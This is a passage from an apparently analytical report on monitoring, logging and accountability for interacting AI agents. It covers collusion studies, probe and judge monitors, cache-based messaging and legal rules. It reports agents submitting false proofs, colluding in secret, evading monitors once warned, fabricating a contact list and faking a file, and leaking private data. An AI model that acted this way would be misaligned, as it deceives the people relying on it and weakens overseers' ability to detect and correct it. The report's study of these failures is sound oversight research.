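Choosing reviewers at random would make such favours harder to trade. Suppose a third of the agents would approve anything and the rest would catch every bad change. An agent that can choose its own reviewer can always pick a lenient one. With one random reviewer, a third of bad changes would get through, and with two, a ninth. The benefit would be smaller where the agents run on the same model, because both reviewers may overlook the same mistake.

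### Reviewers that repeated the work

*Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that almost 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories published research on alphaXiv, a platform for scientific papers, from 19 August to 12 November. The agents produced 936 studies, exchanged nearly 9,500 messages in 229 chats and publicly withdrew claims that turned out to be wrong. One of the laboratories started a journal in which agents were the authors, editors and reviewers.

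The authors supplied their code and data, and the reviewers reran the experiments and found errors that were not visible in the text. An approval backed by a repeated experiment is much harder to trade as a favour, because anyone can run the same code and check the result. Repeating experiments also takes more computing time, so a project with hundreds of changes a day might be reluctant to require it for each one.

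The researchers had two AI judges compare 202 of the agents' papers with recent papers by people, without telling the judges which were which. The agents' papers scored 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour, against 7.00 for people's, and 9.32 against 7.23 for how well the evidence supported the conclusions. People's papers did slightly better on novelty (7.45 against 7.05) and significance (7.34 against 7.04). AI judges may favour the way AI agents write, so human experts need to confirm the large gap in rigour.

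People still chose the broad directions of research, set the budgets, and had to decide which results mattered. Human readers were still needed, though open records and careful reviewers probably left them fewer errors to find.

### Moltbook and the problem of identity

DeepMind knew exactly which agents had posted in its library, but readers of Moltbook, the public network for agents that alarmed Krueger, can't be sure who posted there. The developer Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook in late January 2026 with the slogan "A Social Network for AI Agents. Humans welcome to observe." By 3 March it had 2,852,409 registered agents, 1,772,183 posts and 12,125,773 comments, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026). There were fewer posts than agents, so over a million agents had never started a discussion.

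Anyone can read Moltbook, but it is often unclear who wrote what. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) explains that an agent registers with an API key, a secret code that lets a program use a service, and does not have to name the person it works for. The key links a post to an account but does not show whether the agent wrote it on its own initiative, the agent wrote it on its owner's orders, or a person wrote it and sent it with the agent's key.

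Observers disagree about the role people played in the network's posts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), a study of the network, states that no human users take part. Mint's *The world’s first viral AI assistant has arrived* reports that AI executives think people drove many of the posts by telling their agents what to do. PJ Media's *The Future of the Internet?* (2026), an opinion column, argues that some of the more controversial posts probably came from people pretending to be agents.

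One account proposed a language that people could not understand. If an agent came up with the idea itself, that would support Schmidt's worry about unreadable languages. If the owner asked for something alarming or wrote the post as a joke, it isn't evidence of what agents do on their own. Readers can't tell which happened, even from a complete public archive. The German wiki had the same weakness until OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. Verified identifiers, which some logging proposals include, would at least link an account to someone who could be asked.

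### What openness needs besides visibility

In DeepMind's experiment, the agents could already see the false proofs, and 24 agents objected, so more visibility would have helped little. Three other measures might have limited the damage.

The first is a cap, enforced by the server, of, say, one accepted proof per agent in any 30 minutes. The 14 cheats could then have claimed at most 14 of the last 34 problems before 12:43, even if nobody had noticed them. The cap would rarely have held back honest agents, since the 100 of them found only 37 proofs in the first 57 minutes, though it might have slowed a few of the best. It depends on reliable identities, because a cheat could get around it by opening new accounts, as people can on many public sites.

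Complaints also need an automatic consequence. Once three agents had complained, the system could freeze the library and stop accepting proofs until a person decided what to do. If that took half an hour, the 100 agents would lose at most 50 agent-hours of work. Cheating agents could abuse this rule to delay their rivals, so an agent whose complaint proved baseless should temporarily lose the right to trigger a freeze. An independent checker running on a different model could dismiss the weakest complaints before the freeze took effect.

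Finally, the people in charge have to take credit away from agents that cheated, and do it where other agents can see. Prover-mu decided that the warning was a bluff because the library contained no example of an agent losing anything for cheating. If the organisers had noted beside the first false proof that they had rejected it and suspended its author, the next agent would have had a reason to believe the warning.

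## How well monitors tell collusion from honest cooperation

A monitor has to identify a cheating agent before anyone can take away its credit. DeepMind's researchers could do this by checking the proofs, because whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on what its author intended. Other coordination is harder to judge. If two agents agree privately on who will take which job, they may be avoiding duplicated work or keeping the easy jobs for themselves, and their messages could look the same in both cases.

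Anyone who tests a monitor must decide what counts as collusion. It could cover only agreements that hurt the group, or also any message that proposes one. A failed attempt may do no harm, but agents that failed once may succeed next time. The test also needs honest agents that resemble colluders. If only the colluders talk privately, a monitor that flags every private conversation will get a perfect score.

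### Measuring collusion by what the group loses

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines collusion by its effect on a goal the whole group is supposed to share. Some of the agents collude if their choices lower the group's score by at least a set amount from its normal level. In one task, agents divide up software jobs. The group earns points for each job it takes on, with more for urgent ones, and loses points when a job doesn't suit the agent that claimed it or when two agents claim the same job.

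The researchers define an agent's regret as the extra points it could have gained by choosing differently while the others kept their choices. If two colluders have an average regret of 1 point and the other agents average 4, the colluders' advantage is 3 points. Separately, an AI judge reads the messages and rates the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. Comparing the two measures reveals agents that plan to collude but don't, and agents that gain an advantage without saying anything suspicious.

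In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents in each group a private channel without suggesting that they collude. Across 19 models, the judge's rating rose by 0.51 on average. The pair's advantage rose by 0.31 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on what the agents did. The advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, but if a rise and a fall were equally likely for each model, it would rise for at least 11 about a third of the time.

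The higher ratings are also weak evidence of collusion. On one of the judge's scales, a 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, and only two models' ratings rose by a full point or more. The researchers' examples of unprompted collusion include a message that would also be welcome in honest cooperation, in which an agent claims a job that suits its skills and suggests, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!"

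A follow-up with 50 runs of GPT-4.1 mini did find a 2.18-point gain in advantage (0.07 to 4.30), but the researchers had picked that model because it already showed a large effect. They also acknowledge that the channel gave the pair both secrecy and more room to talk, and either could explain a gain.

Collusion may also not show up in a group's total score. In a simulated hospital network, coalitions that included the agent distributing supplies usually gained an advantage when told to favour themselves, while the network as a whole did about as well as one with only honest agents. An evaluation therefore needs to measure who gained as well as how much the group lost. Both require knowing what each agent could have achieved, which is easy to calculate in a simulation but rarely possible in ordinary work.

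Human judgement is not a much more reliable standard. Three people rated 36 of the transcripts, and the AI judge agreed with their consensus about as well as an individual person did. But on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the people's agreement with one another was 0.76 on whether collusion occurred and 0.51 on whether agents planned to persuade, deceive or manipulate others.

### Honest agents that resemble colluders

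Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested monitors against several kinds of honest lookalike. In their main task, a committee of three to eight agents discusses a case for four rounds and then votes. The evidence supports one option, and colluders have secret instructions to push the other, which the researchers call the target. Two or more colluders also share a private channel. The honest groups include:

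| Honest group | What it has in common with colluders | What makes it honest |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinators | Extra instructions and a private channel | The instructions have an honest motive |
| Refusers | The same instructions to collude | They decline in private |
| Open advocates | A preference for the target | They are free to disclose it |
| Groups under cost pressure | A reason to choose the target | The chair gives the reason publicly |

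Most of the monitors were probes, small programs that learn which patterns in a language model's activations go with collusion. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model computes as it writes. Mohsin and Rahman often score a monitor by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen colluder as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest agent. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

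Earlier tests had produced scores close to 1, partly because they ran the monitor after the vote. At that point, a rule that flags any committee in which somebody voted for the target scores 0.99 at finding successful collusion. The rule can't work before the vote, when there is still time to intervene, because there are no votes to check. Two AI judges that read the discussion scored 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. Mohsin and Rahman therefore ran their main tests before the vote and counted all 1,000 attempts at collusion, not only the 412 that succeeded.

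Tests on agents that refused to collude revealed a more serious fault. A probe built by a published method scored 0.46 at telling colluders from these refusers. A second published detector, which the researchers had to rebuild because its code is not public, flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of honest coordinators. Both mainly detected that an agent had received special instructions. A company that penalised every agent flagged this way would also punish agents that refused to collude.

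The table shows how many attempts each monitor caught before the vote, when it could wrongly flag 1% of honest committees:

| Monitor | What it examines | Attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Tracker of which option each agent supports | Public messages | 5% |
| Probe built by the published method | Activations | 6% |
| Better of two AI judges | Public messages | 25% |
| Probe trained on agents' free choices | Activations | 45% |
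| Probe trained with honest lookalikes | Activations | 86% |

The 86% is less impressive than it looks. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the secret instructions from the agents' context, the probe's score at telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It also flagged 59% of the runs in which colluders received the instructions but never acted on them.

The 45% probe comes closer to detecting the decision to collude. The researchers trained it on agents that all received the same invitation to collude and could choose whether to join, so the probe could not identify colluders by detecting the invitation. More training examples did not improve it.

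In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote, so monitors that read only the discussion had little to find. Only about 14% of these quiet attempts succeeded, compared with 78% of those in which a colluder spoke up, and they account for 19% of all successes. A text monitor therefore has something to read in most successful attempts, but honest agents also argue for the target, so doing so is weak evidence of collusion.

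In Mohsin and Rahman's own results, an AI judge that read the same discussions caught 25%. This contradicts their view that the 5% is the most anyone could catch by reading the public record. The wording of a message evidently contains clues beyond the option it supports.

All of these colluders were told to collude or invited to join. The researchers also tested the lookalike-trained probe, without retraining, on another team's examples of agents that colluded openly without instructions. It scored 0.50, while a simple program that checked only which words appeared scored 0.89. The agents on OpenAI's message boards and in Anthropic's pricing game also discussed their plans openly, so reading the messages may be the better way to detect collusion that nobody asked for.

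### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose a company's agents send 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are collusive, and a monitor catches 90% of the collusive messages but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It catches 900 collusive messages and flags 0.02 × 99,000 = 1,980 innocent ones, so only 31% of its 2,880 alarms are correct.

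In general, if a share b of messages is collusive, and the monitor catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the share of alarms that are correct is:

bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

With the same monitor, the result depends heavily on b:

| Collusive messages per 100,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
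| 100 | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |

If a person needs ten minutes to check an alarm, checking 2,880 alarms takes 480 hours a week, the full working time of 12 people. If the company also pauses an agent for half an hour after each alarm, it loses 990 hours of legitimate work to false alarms, plus the time other agents spend waiting. In the earlier model, checking adds to c, the cost of recording, and pauses reduce B, the value of coordination.

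Agents may also learn to avoid anything that triggers an alarm. Idowu and colleagues warn that harsh penalties could make agents too cautious to cooperate even when it is legitimate and efficient. A monitor that looks for suspiciously similar choices could also flag agents that didn't coordinate, like the 18 in Anthropic's test that picked the same branch name.

A company can reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive. Mohsin and Rahman's best probe still caught 70% of attempts when it was limited to wrongly flagging one honest committee in 1,000. If it did equally well on the 100,000 messages, it would raise 700 correct alarms and 99 false ones. But a setting chosen for one kind of work does not work reliably for another. When the researchers moved probes between committee votes and code reviews, a setting meant to flag 1% of honest groups flagged 2.5% in one direction and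 4% in the other. On 99,000 innocent messages, 4% would be 3,960 false alarms. The company would need to adjust the monitor's sensitivity for each kind of work, though it could do so using only honest examples.

The company could also monitor only agents with unusual power, such as the supply agent in the hospital simulation. Suppose such agents send 20,000 of the messages, including 800 of the 1,000 collusive ones. Monitoring only those agents would give 720 correct alarms and 384 false ones, so 65% of the alarms would be correct. The company would miss the 200 collusive messages from other agents.

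The response to suspected collusion should depend on how strong the evidence is. Idowu and colleagues suggest closer scrutiny after a weak signal, restricted communication after a stronger one, and penalties only when confidence is high. An agent can then keep working while someone checks a doubtful alarm, unless the agent is about to do something irreversible.

### Messages that people cannot read

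AI judges and human investigators need something to read, but agents don't always have to write to one another. A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has processed in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. One agent can pass this cache to another instead of turning its results into words. Liu (2026) explains in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of such methods, that each token carries at most about 17 bits of information, and that choosing one discards the alternatives the model considered and how confident it was.

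In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) trained a program that translates one model's cache into a form another can use. When the two models started with different information, this method was 8.5 times faster than communicating in text, and exactly correct answers rose by 23%. The researchers describe the experiments as early. If the speedup applies only to messages, and messages take up a fifth of a job's time, the whole job would take about 18% less time.

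Some of the reported gains may not come from communication. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) replaced the sender's numerical message with one produced for a different problem. On a set of mathematics problems, the correct message raised a small model's score by 15 points, but the wrong message raised it by 8.3. On easier problems, the correct message made almost no difference overall.

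Requiring agents to use language people can read would forbid these exchanges. It would restrict only the form of communication, so the traveller's agent and the hotel's agent could still bargain over the room. The rule would have the smallest downside between companies. According to *KVMARK* (2026), a paper on protecting caches from tampering, agents can pass a cache directly only if they share a model architecture. A cache may also reveal private information the sender was working with, so a hotel has its own reason not to hand one over. Liu likewise recommends text when different organisations need to connect or people need to oversee the work.

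Requiring readable messages reduces the value of coordination more for agents that work closely together inside one company, where speed matters most. Suppose the rule reduces that value from 100 to 98 and the expected harm is 200, as in the earlier model. The rule is then worth having if readable messages raise d, the share of harm that recording prevents, by more than one percentage point. If the expected harm is 10, they must raise d by more than 20 points.

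Readable text does not guarantee that a reader will understand what agents are doing, as the investigators who studied OpenAI's transcripts found. Agents can also sometimes recognise a shared intention that a monitor misses, as Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Else Is In?*

The rule also needs a definition of where one agent ends and another begins, because two copies of a model that share a cache work much like a single system. The rule applies most clearly where a message leaves a company or leads to an action such as a payment. Letting agents send numerical messages with a written summary would preserve more of the speed, but somebody would have to check that the summary matches the message.

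### What the tests imply about d

If all attempts are equally harmful, d is the share of attempts a monitor catches multiplied by the share of harm from those caught attempts that people or automatic rules then prevent. If a monitor catches 45% of attempts and the response prevents half their harm, d is about 0.23. Even the probe that caught 86% would reach only 0.43 with the same response. In the upper row of the earlier table, where a tenth of the harm still occurred under restriction, recording had to prevent more than 45% of the harm to be the better policy.

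An automatic response can raise d considerably. Nakamura and colleagues tested a monitor that read a private channel and posted any collusion it found on the group's public board. Across 40 pairs of runs, it cut the average advantage of agents instructed to collude from 3.80 points to 0.42, an 89% reduction. The confidence interval is wide, from a reduction of about 19% to the removal of the whole advantage. The researchers also told the monitor to flag any private agreement between agents about who would take which job, so it would probably have flagged honest pairs too, but they did not report a test on such pairs.

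Agents that know about a monitor may be harder to catch. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents that a monitor was examining their messages and activations, the share of collusion attempts it caught fell from 87% to 71%. It fell to 55% when they also told the colluders to avoid detection, though resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. Training agents to evade the probe might lower the figure further, but they did not test this.

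Detection also depends on what the monitor can access. A company that runs all the agents can use probes, but a regulator investigating two companies' agents, or a company that rents a closed model, may have only the agents' messages. In the committee test, the better AI judge caught 25% of attempts from the public messages, so d could not have exceeded 0.25 there even with a perfect response. The value of d could be much higher for agents that plan openly, but it would be close to zero if agents colluded through prices alone and the monitor read only messages.

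## Proposals to log what agents say to one another

A company normally records only its own side of an exchange between agents, which limits what a monitor can read. Since 2024, researchers and institutes have proposed fuller records of interactions between agents. Most of these proposals also include some restrictions.

### The four parts of coordination transparency

Bohr wants people to observe and steer exchanges between agents while they are happening. The hotel agents from the Lisbon example can illustrate the four parts of his "coordination transparency":

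1. Interaction logging keeps the offers of €165 and €145.
2. Live coordination monitoring looks for patterns across many exchanges as they happen. A monitor might notice that 12 hotels' agents raised their rates within the same minute.
3. Intervention hooks are points where somebody can pause an exchange or reroute it, for example by holding the 12 new rates until a person has checked them.
4. Boundary conditions limit how agents may interact. A rule might forbid rival hotels' agents to contact one another, or cap how often they change their rates.

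Despite its name, Bohr's proposal mixes transparency with restriction. Only its logging and monitoring are forms of transparency. Its boundary conditions are restrictions that always apply, and its intervention hook is a restriction that somebody can switch on. The proposal gives up some of the value of coordination to prevent harm that a log would only record.

Somebody must also have the authority to use a hook. A hotel can pause its own agent but not its rivals'. Bohr does not want to restore centralised human control, but pausing 12 companies' agents at once seems to require a central body, such as a booking site or a regulator.

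*Auditable Agents* (2026) discusses the view that blocking harmful actions as they happen matters more than examining them later, and points out that even a human override needs a record of where it came from. If somebody releases the 12 rates, for example, an inspector may later need to know who did so and why.

### Where the idea came from

Much of this goes back to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which examined agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Its authors offered all three as options that needed more study and did not ask for immediate adoption. They include Krueger, who now calls for a shutdown of advanced AI development, and Hammond, the lead author of the survey on multi-agent risks.

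An agent identifier shows that a message came from an agent, and may show which one. It can include a card listing the agent's user, goals, permissions and safety test results. Identifiers also make it easier to restrict agents. For example, a bank could refuse an agent whose card lacks a security guarantee. Perplexity feared this kind of restriction when it declined to identify its shopping agent to Amazon.

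Real-time monitoring can check messages without storing them. Chan and colleagues compare it to a chat filter that deletes a harmful message without keeping a copy. Such monitoring works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit. Activity logs keep selected inputs and outputs so that investigators can reconstruct events later, and they can record more detail when the risk is higher.

The companies that run agents for customers can do most of this logging, because they already see the agents' inputs and outputs. People who run downloadable models on their own computers bypass those companies. Chan and colleagues suggest that firms renting out computing power could detect large deployments of this kind, but small ones would still go undetected.

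The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, announced on 2 September 2026, came out of a workshop with the Brookings Institution in Paris. The foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026) reports that 40 experts took part. The memo addresses similar topics under the headings "identify" and "monitor". It also proposes tests of how agents behave together, incident reporting, and incentives such as liability, insurance and purchasing standards. It recommends automatic containment so that it can keep up with the agents.

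AI Frontiers describes related proposals informed by another workshop, held in August 2026. They combine agent identifiers, published "model deployment cards" that would report how agents behave in use, and options for limiting what agents can do in the financial system. The limits are meant to stop a rogue agent from acquiring large amounts of money.

### The Australian report

The most detailed guidance is in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. It lists controls that organisations could use but makes no policy recommendations. It distinguishes agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations that share an agreement, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common rules. An organisation can do less by itself in the second case than in the first, and least in the third.

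The report recommends logging each message and how each agent interpreted it. It also favours tagging shared files with their origin, because agents can mislead one another without sending messages. In mid-2025, four agents in a public experiment called the AI Village were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked another agent to look the list up, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list existed, and they spent four days searching for the contacts, though people repeatedly told them there were none. A message log would have contained o3's claim but might not have shown who made the file or that it was empty.

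The same report recommends fixed message formats, which restrict how agents communicate. It cites a study in which roughly one in three failures in groups of agents came from poor coordination, including not asking for clarification. A format with required fields forces an agent to notice when information is missing.

| Measure | Chan and colleagues | Bohr | Cooperative AI Foundation | *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* |
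|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Yes | Not one of the four parts | Yes | Yes |
| Logs | Yes | Yes | Infrastructure for tracing responsibility | Yes |
| Live monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power to stop agents | Yes | Yes | Automatic containment | Yes |
| Standing limits on contact | Services may refuse agents | Yes | Not one of the five areas | Approved channels, fixed formats |

### A wrong order that passes through three companies

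Suppose a hotel tells its purchasing agent to buy 40 double mattresses, each 160 cm wide, for at most €12,000. The agent delegates the job to a procurement company's agent, which places the order with a wholesaler's agent on 4 May. The 40 mattresses that arrive on 12 May are only 140 cm wide.

The procurement company's agent had left out the width because it assumed that all double mattresses were 160 cm wide. The wholesaler's agent uses "double" to mean 140 cm. An investigator could work this out if each company's log had the following fields:

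| Field | Procurement company's entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Job number shared by all three companies | H-731 | Which entries belong together |
| Step, and the step that led to it | 2, from 1 | How the job was delegated |
| Time | 4 May, 10:02 | Which instructions were in force |
| Sender and receiver | Its agent 17, wholesaler's agent 5 | Who asked whom |
| Person responsible and current authority | Hotel's purchasing manager, up to €12,000 | Whether anyone authorised the order |
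| Exact message | "40 double mattresses by 12 May" | That the width is missing |
| Agent's interpretation | All doubles are 160 cm wide | Why the width is missing |
| Result | Order accepted | What the agent reported back |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample log format with most of these fields, but it has no field for the text of the message or the agent's interpretation. In that format, all three companies would have recorded a completed task, with no sign of a mistake.

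The log also needs to record what the agent is authorised to do when it acts. In an example from the Australian report, a company lowers its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A log that held only the original limit would make the purchase look authorised.

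A fixed order form might have prevented the mistake with the mattresses. If the form had required a width, the wholesaler's agent would have noticed that it was missing and asked for it. The log can be used to explain the mistake only after the mattresses have arrived. But if the form had only a "size" field, the procurement company's agent could have entered "double", with the same result. As the Australian report warns, two companies can attach different meanings to a field such as "deadline" or "authorised", so they have to agree on definitions as well as a format.

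### When one company keeps no log

When agents from two companies exchange a message, both companies can log it. If one company keeps no log, nobody can check its partners' accounts of their messages with it, and there is no record of what its own agent did.

| Company without a log | What the other two logs show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel | The procurement company received a request for 160 cm and left out the width | Whether the hotel's manager approved the request |
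| Procurement company | The hotel asked for 160 cm, and the wholesaler received an order with no width | Why the width disappeared |
| Wholesaler | The procurement company sent an order with no width | Whether the wholesaler's agent asked about the width |

If only the procurement company lacks a log, the other two companies' logs can also be hard to match. The procurement company may have ordered mattresses for five hotels that morning. Unless its agent passed on the job number H-731, an investigator would have to guess which order came from which hotel.

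*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the same break in more general terms. Every agent in a chain can have a valid identity even when the link between the last action and the person who requested it is lost. The paper cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their computing environments. If three companies each had an independent 28% chance of having this ability, all three would have it in about 2% of cases (0.28³). The true share is probably higher, because companies that keep good records may prefer partners that do too. But even if 90% of companies could trace actions this way, the figure for three would be only 73%.

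Complete logs will not always identify a culprit. The Australian report describes cases in which no single step was decisive because several reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. The hotel's case is similar, since "double" has more than one ordinary meaning. The companies could avoid some of the argument by agreeing in advance which of them is responsible for checking sizes.

### Records that the other companies can trust

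Once the wrong mattresses arrive, each company has a reason to alter its log. The Australian report suggests that each company cryptographically sign its records of its own agents' actions. A signature commits the company to its account, although it does not prove that an action took place. If the procurement company's agent also signs the order it sends, the wholesaler can keep the signed copy, and the procurement company cannot later claim that it asked for 160 cm.

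An agent with access to the key that signs the log could sign a false history. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol, therefore keeps the key in the kernel, the core of the operating system, out of the agent's reach. A chain of hashes links the log entries, so a hacker who takes over the agent cannot rewrite earlier entries but can still make the agent submit false new ones for signing.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) is designed for disputes like the one over the mattresses, in which companies disagree about whether an agent had authority to act. It requires that a neutral third party be able to verify the records without trusting either side, and it anchors them to a blockchain.

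### Costs of logging and proposed remedies

The privacy risk grows as people delegate more of their lives to agents. Chan and colleagues point out that a record of what someone's agents do may reveal almost as much as a record of what the person does. They suggest collecting less data where the risk is low and giving access to the rest in stages. A regulator investigating high hotel rates could start with city averages, then ask for records without guests' names. It would get the names only if it had a compelling reason, which an independent adjudicator could assess.

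Early deletion also protects privacy, but it can remove a record before anyone knows it is needed. In 2024, Google's "no-logging" option for business customers kept records for 72 hours. Under that limit, the record of the mattress order would have disappeared on 7 May, five days before anyone saw the mattresses. Companies could instead delete a record a fixed time after delivery, once the buyer has had a chance to complain.

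Trade secrets are at greatest risk when logs include agents' reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to record how an agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it found influenced it. These records would help explain the missing width, but they might also reveal the highest price the hotel was prepared to pay. The companies could share only the messages their agents sent each other and let a confidential auditor review the reasoning.

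A company can also prove that a single entry is genuine without revealing the rest of its log. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) draws on a method already used to audit websites' security certificates:

1. The company computes a hash of every entry in the log.
2. It combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until only one hash remains.
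3. It signs the final hash and gives it to the other companies or a neutral body.
4. In a dispute, it reveals the relevant entry and one neighbouring hash from each level.
5. The other side recomputes the final hash and checks that it matches.

Checking that an entry is in a log of n entries requires about log₂ n neighbouring hashes, or 20 for a log of a million entries. The company should add a random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, somebody could discover a short entry, such as a price, by hashing every plausible value until one matched.

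Storage is a weaker objection for ordinary messages. If a company's agents exchange a million messages a day at two kilobytes each, a year's log takes up 730 gigabytes, which costs about $15 a month to store at an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month. Reading the messages costs far more, as the investigation of OpenAI's agents showed, and so does combining many companies' records in one place, as US regulators do with stock orders. The usual remedy is to log important actions in full and only summarise or sample the rest. But it can be hard to tell in advance what is important. If an agent leaves the width out of a mattress order, for example, the omission may look unimportant until the mattresses arrive.

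Logs can also leak, and they may contain information that the agents should never have sent. The Australian report cites an experiment in which agents summarising meetings disclosed private information about 40% of the time, even when explicitly told to protect it. A log would record every such disclosure. One remedy is to give agents placeholders such as "guest 12" and have separate software fill in the real name at the last step. Anyone who stole the log would then get only the placeholders, provided the company stored the list of names elsewhere.

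Centralised surveillance is harder to prevent, because an agency could misuse its access without breaking into anything. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or the companies that run agents could use visibility measures to monitor people's private activities. They suggest data trusts, in which users or their accountable representatives decide who may use the records. Another approach is to identify only the largest users. The US futures regulator, for example, collects personal details of traders above a certain volume. It uses these details to combine each trader's accounts at different brokers, because traders could otherwise easily avoid the threshold by splitting their trades. For the same reason, a threshold for agents would need identifiers that link all of one owner's agents.

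### Who should hold the logs

Companies can keep their own logs cheaply and without sharing their secrets. But a company that holds the only copy can decide which parts an investigator sees. The investigators of the July attack misread a key word in the record until OpenAI gave them a broader set of transcripts. An auditor with direct access avoids this problem, though an auditor that the company chooses and pays may hesitate to criticise it. A government archive would make it easier to compare companies, but would be the most attractive target for thieves and the easiest to use for surveillance.

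*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives responsibility for keeping records consistent to whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that assigns work to agents. Within one company, it is clear who that is. But the hotel, the procurement company and the wholesaler may each run their own orchestration layer, so the duty could fall on all of them or on none. A shared marketplace could settle this by requiring traders to use a common job number and keep signed records.

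On the open internet, nobody can impose such conditions. According to the Australian report, technical standards for agents' identities exist, but no widely trusted body issues those identities. The report compares this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by automatically issuing free security certificates until nearly every site had one.

There is little need for a central archive to trace a single fault. Each company can keep its own signed log and deposit the final hash with a neutral body every day. An auditor or regulator could then demand the entries for job H-731 from all three companies. This arrangement would not reveal 12 hotels raising their rates together, because nobody would be looking at all 12. A competition authority would need a continuous feed from every hotel to detect that, but the feed could be limited to prices and times, without guests' names or messages.

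### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically. Companies must generally keep these logs for at least six months. These duties do not yet apply. Amendments moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review.

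Even then, the hotel's agent would probably be exempt, because buying mattresses is not a high-risk use. The Act also applies its logging duty to each system separately. Three companies could all comply without using the same job number, and an investigator would still have trouble matching their records.

The Act's rules on incidents have a similar weakness, at least as the European Commission first proposed to interpret them. Article 73 requires companies to report serious incidents that involve high-risk systems. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticised the Commission's draft guidelines for assuming that one system causes each incident. They give the example of German fuel prices, which rose as pricing programs reacted to one another, although no single program failed. They also think the draft would not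 clearly have covered the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, because its harm built up from many small tasks.

In January 2026, Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticised the draft guidelines, which they expected to take effect that August. They want the guidelines to cover harm that arises from interactions or accumulates over time, and to let users, researchers and whistleblowers report it. Outside reports would help because a company may see nothing wrong with its own system. A petrol station's owner, for instance, knows what the station charges but not whether software has raised margins across the country. For the same reason, companies would struggle to obey a duty to report every contribution to gradual harm. A regulator that monitors the whole market is better placed to notice the pattern and ask each company for its records.

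In the UK, the regulators' joint paper of March 2026 calls for reliable logs but places no duty on companies.

The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act in the United States relies on liability. Liability can encourage logging, because a company may need records to defend itself, but it can also discourage it. Suppose the hotel loses €12,000 on the mattresses, and a court makes each of the three companies pay €4,000 if nobody can trace the fault. If good records would show that the procurement company was at fault, it would have to pay the full €12,000, so it saves €8,000 by keeping none. A company that makes frequent mistakes would therefore have good reason to prefer incomplete logs.

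A court or legislature could reverse this incentive by presuming that a company without a log was at fault. The procurement company would then gain nothing by keeping no records, and the two careful companies could use their logs to clear themselves. The presumption would be harsh on a small business that lost its records by accident, so the law might let the business offer other evidence.

Insurers could also require companies to keep logs as a condition of cover. But Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that Great American, AIG and W. R. Berkley were seeking to exclude certain AI-related liabilities from their policies. Without insurance, a small company that causes a large loss may be unable to pay for it, even if the logs prove that it was responsible.

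## The record of every US stock order, as a test of logging at scale

In the United States, the Consolidated Audit Trail records what happens to every order for a listed share or option, from the moment a broker receives it until it is filled or cancelled. Nobody has yet run a similar shared log of AI agents' messages across a whole industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, proposed the trail 20 days after the flash crash of 6 May 2010.

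### The crash of 6 May 2010

The crash started in the market for S&P 500 futures, which are contracts whose value follows the share prices of 500 large companies. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

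| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The selling program started |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, which had bought many of the contracts, began selling too, and the price fell by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The price fell by a further 1.7% |
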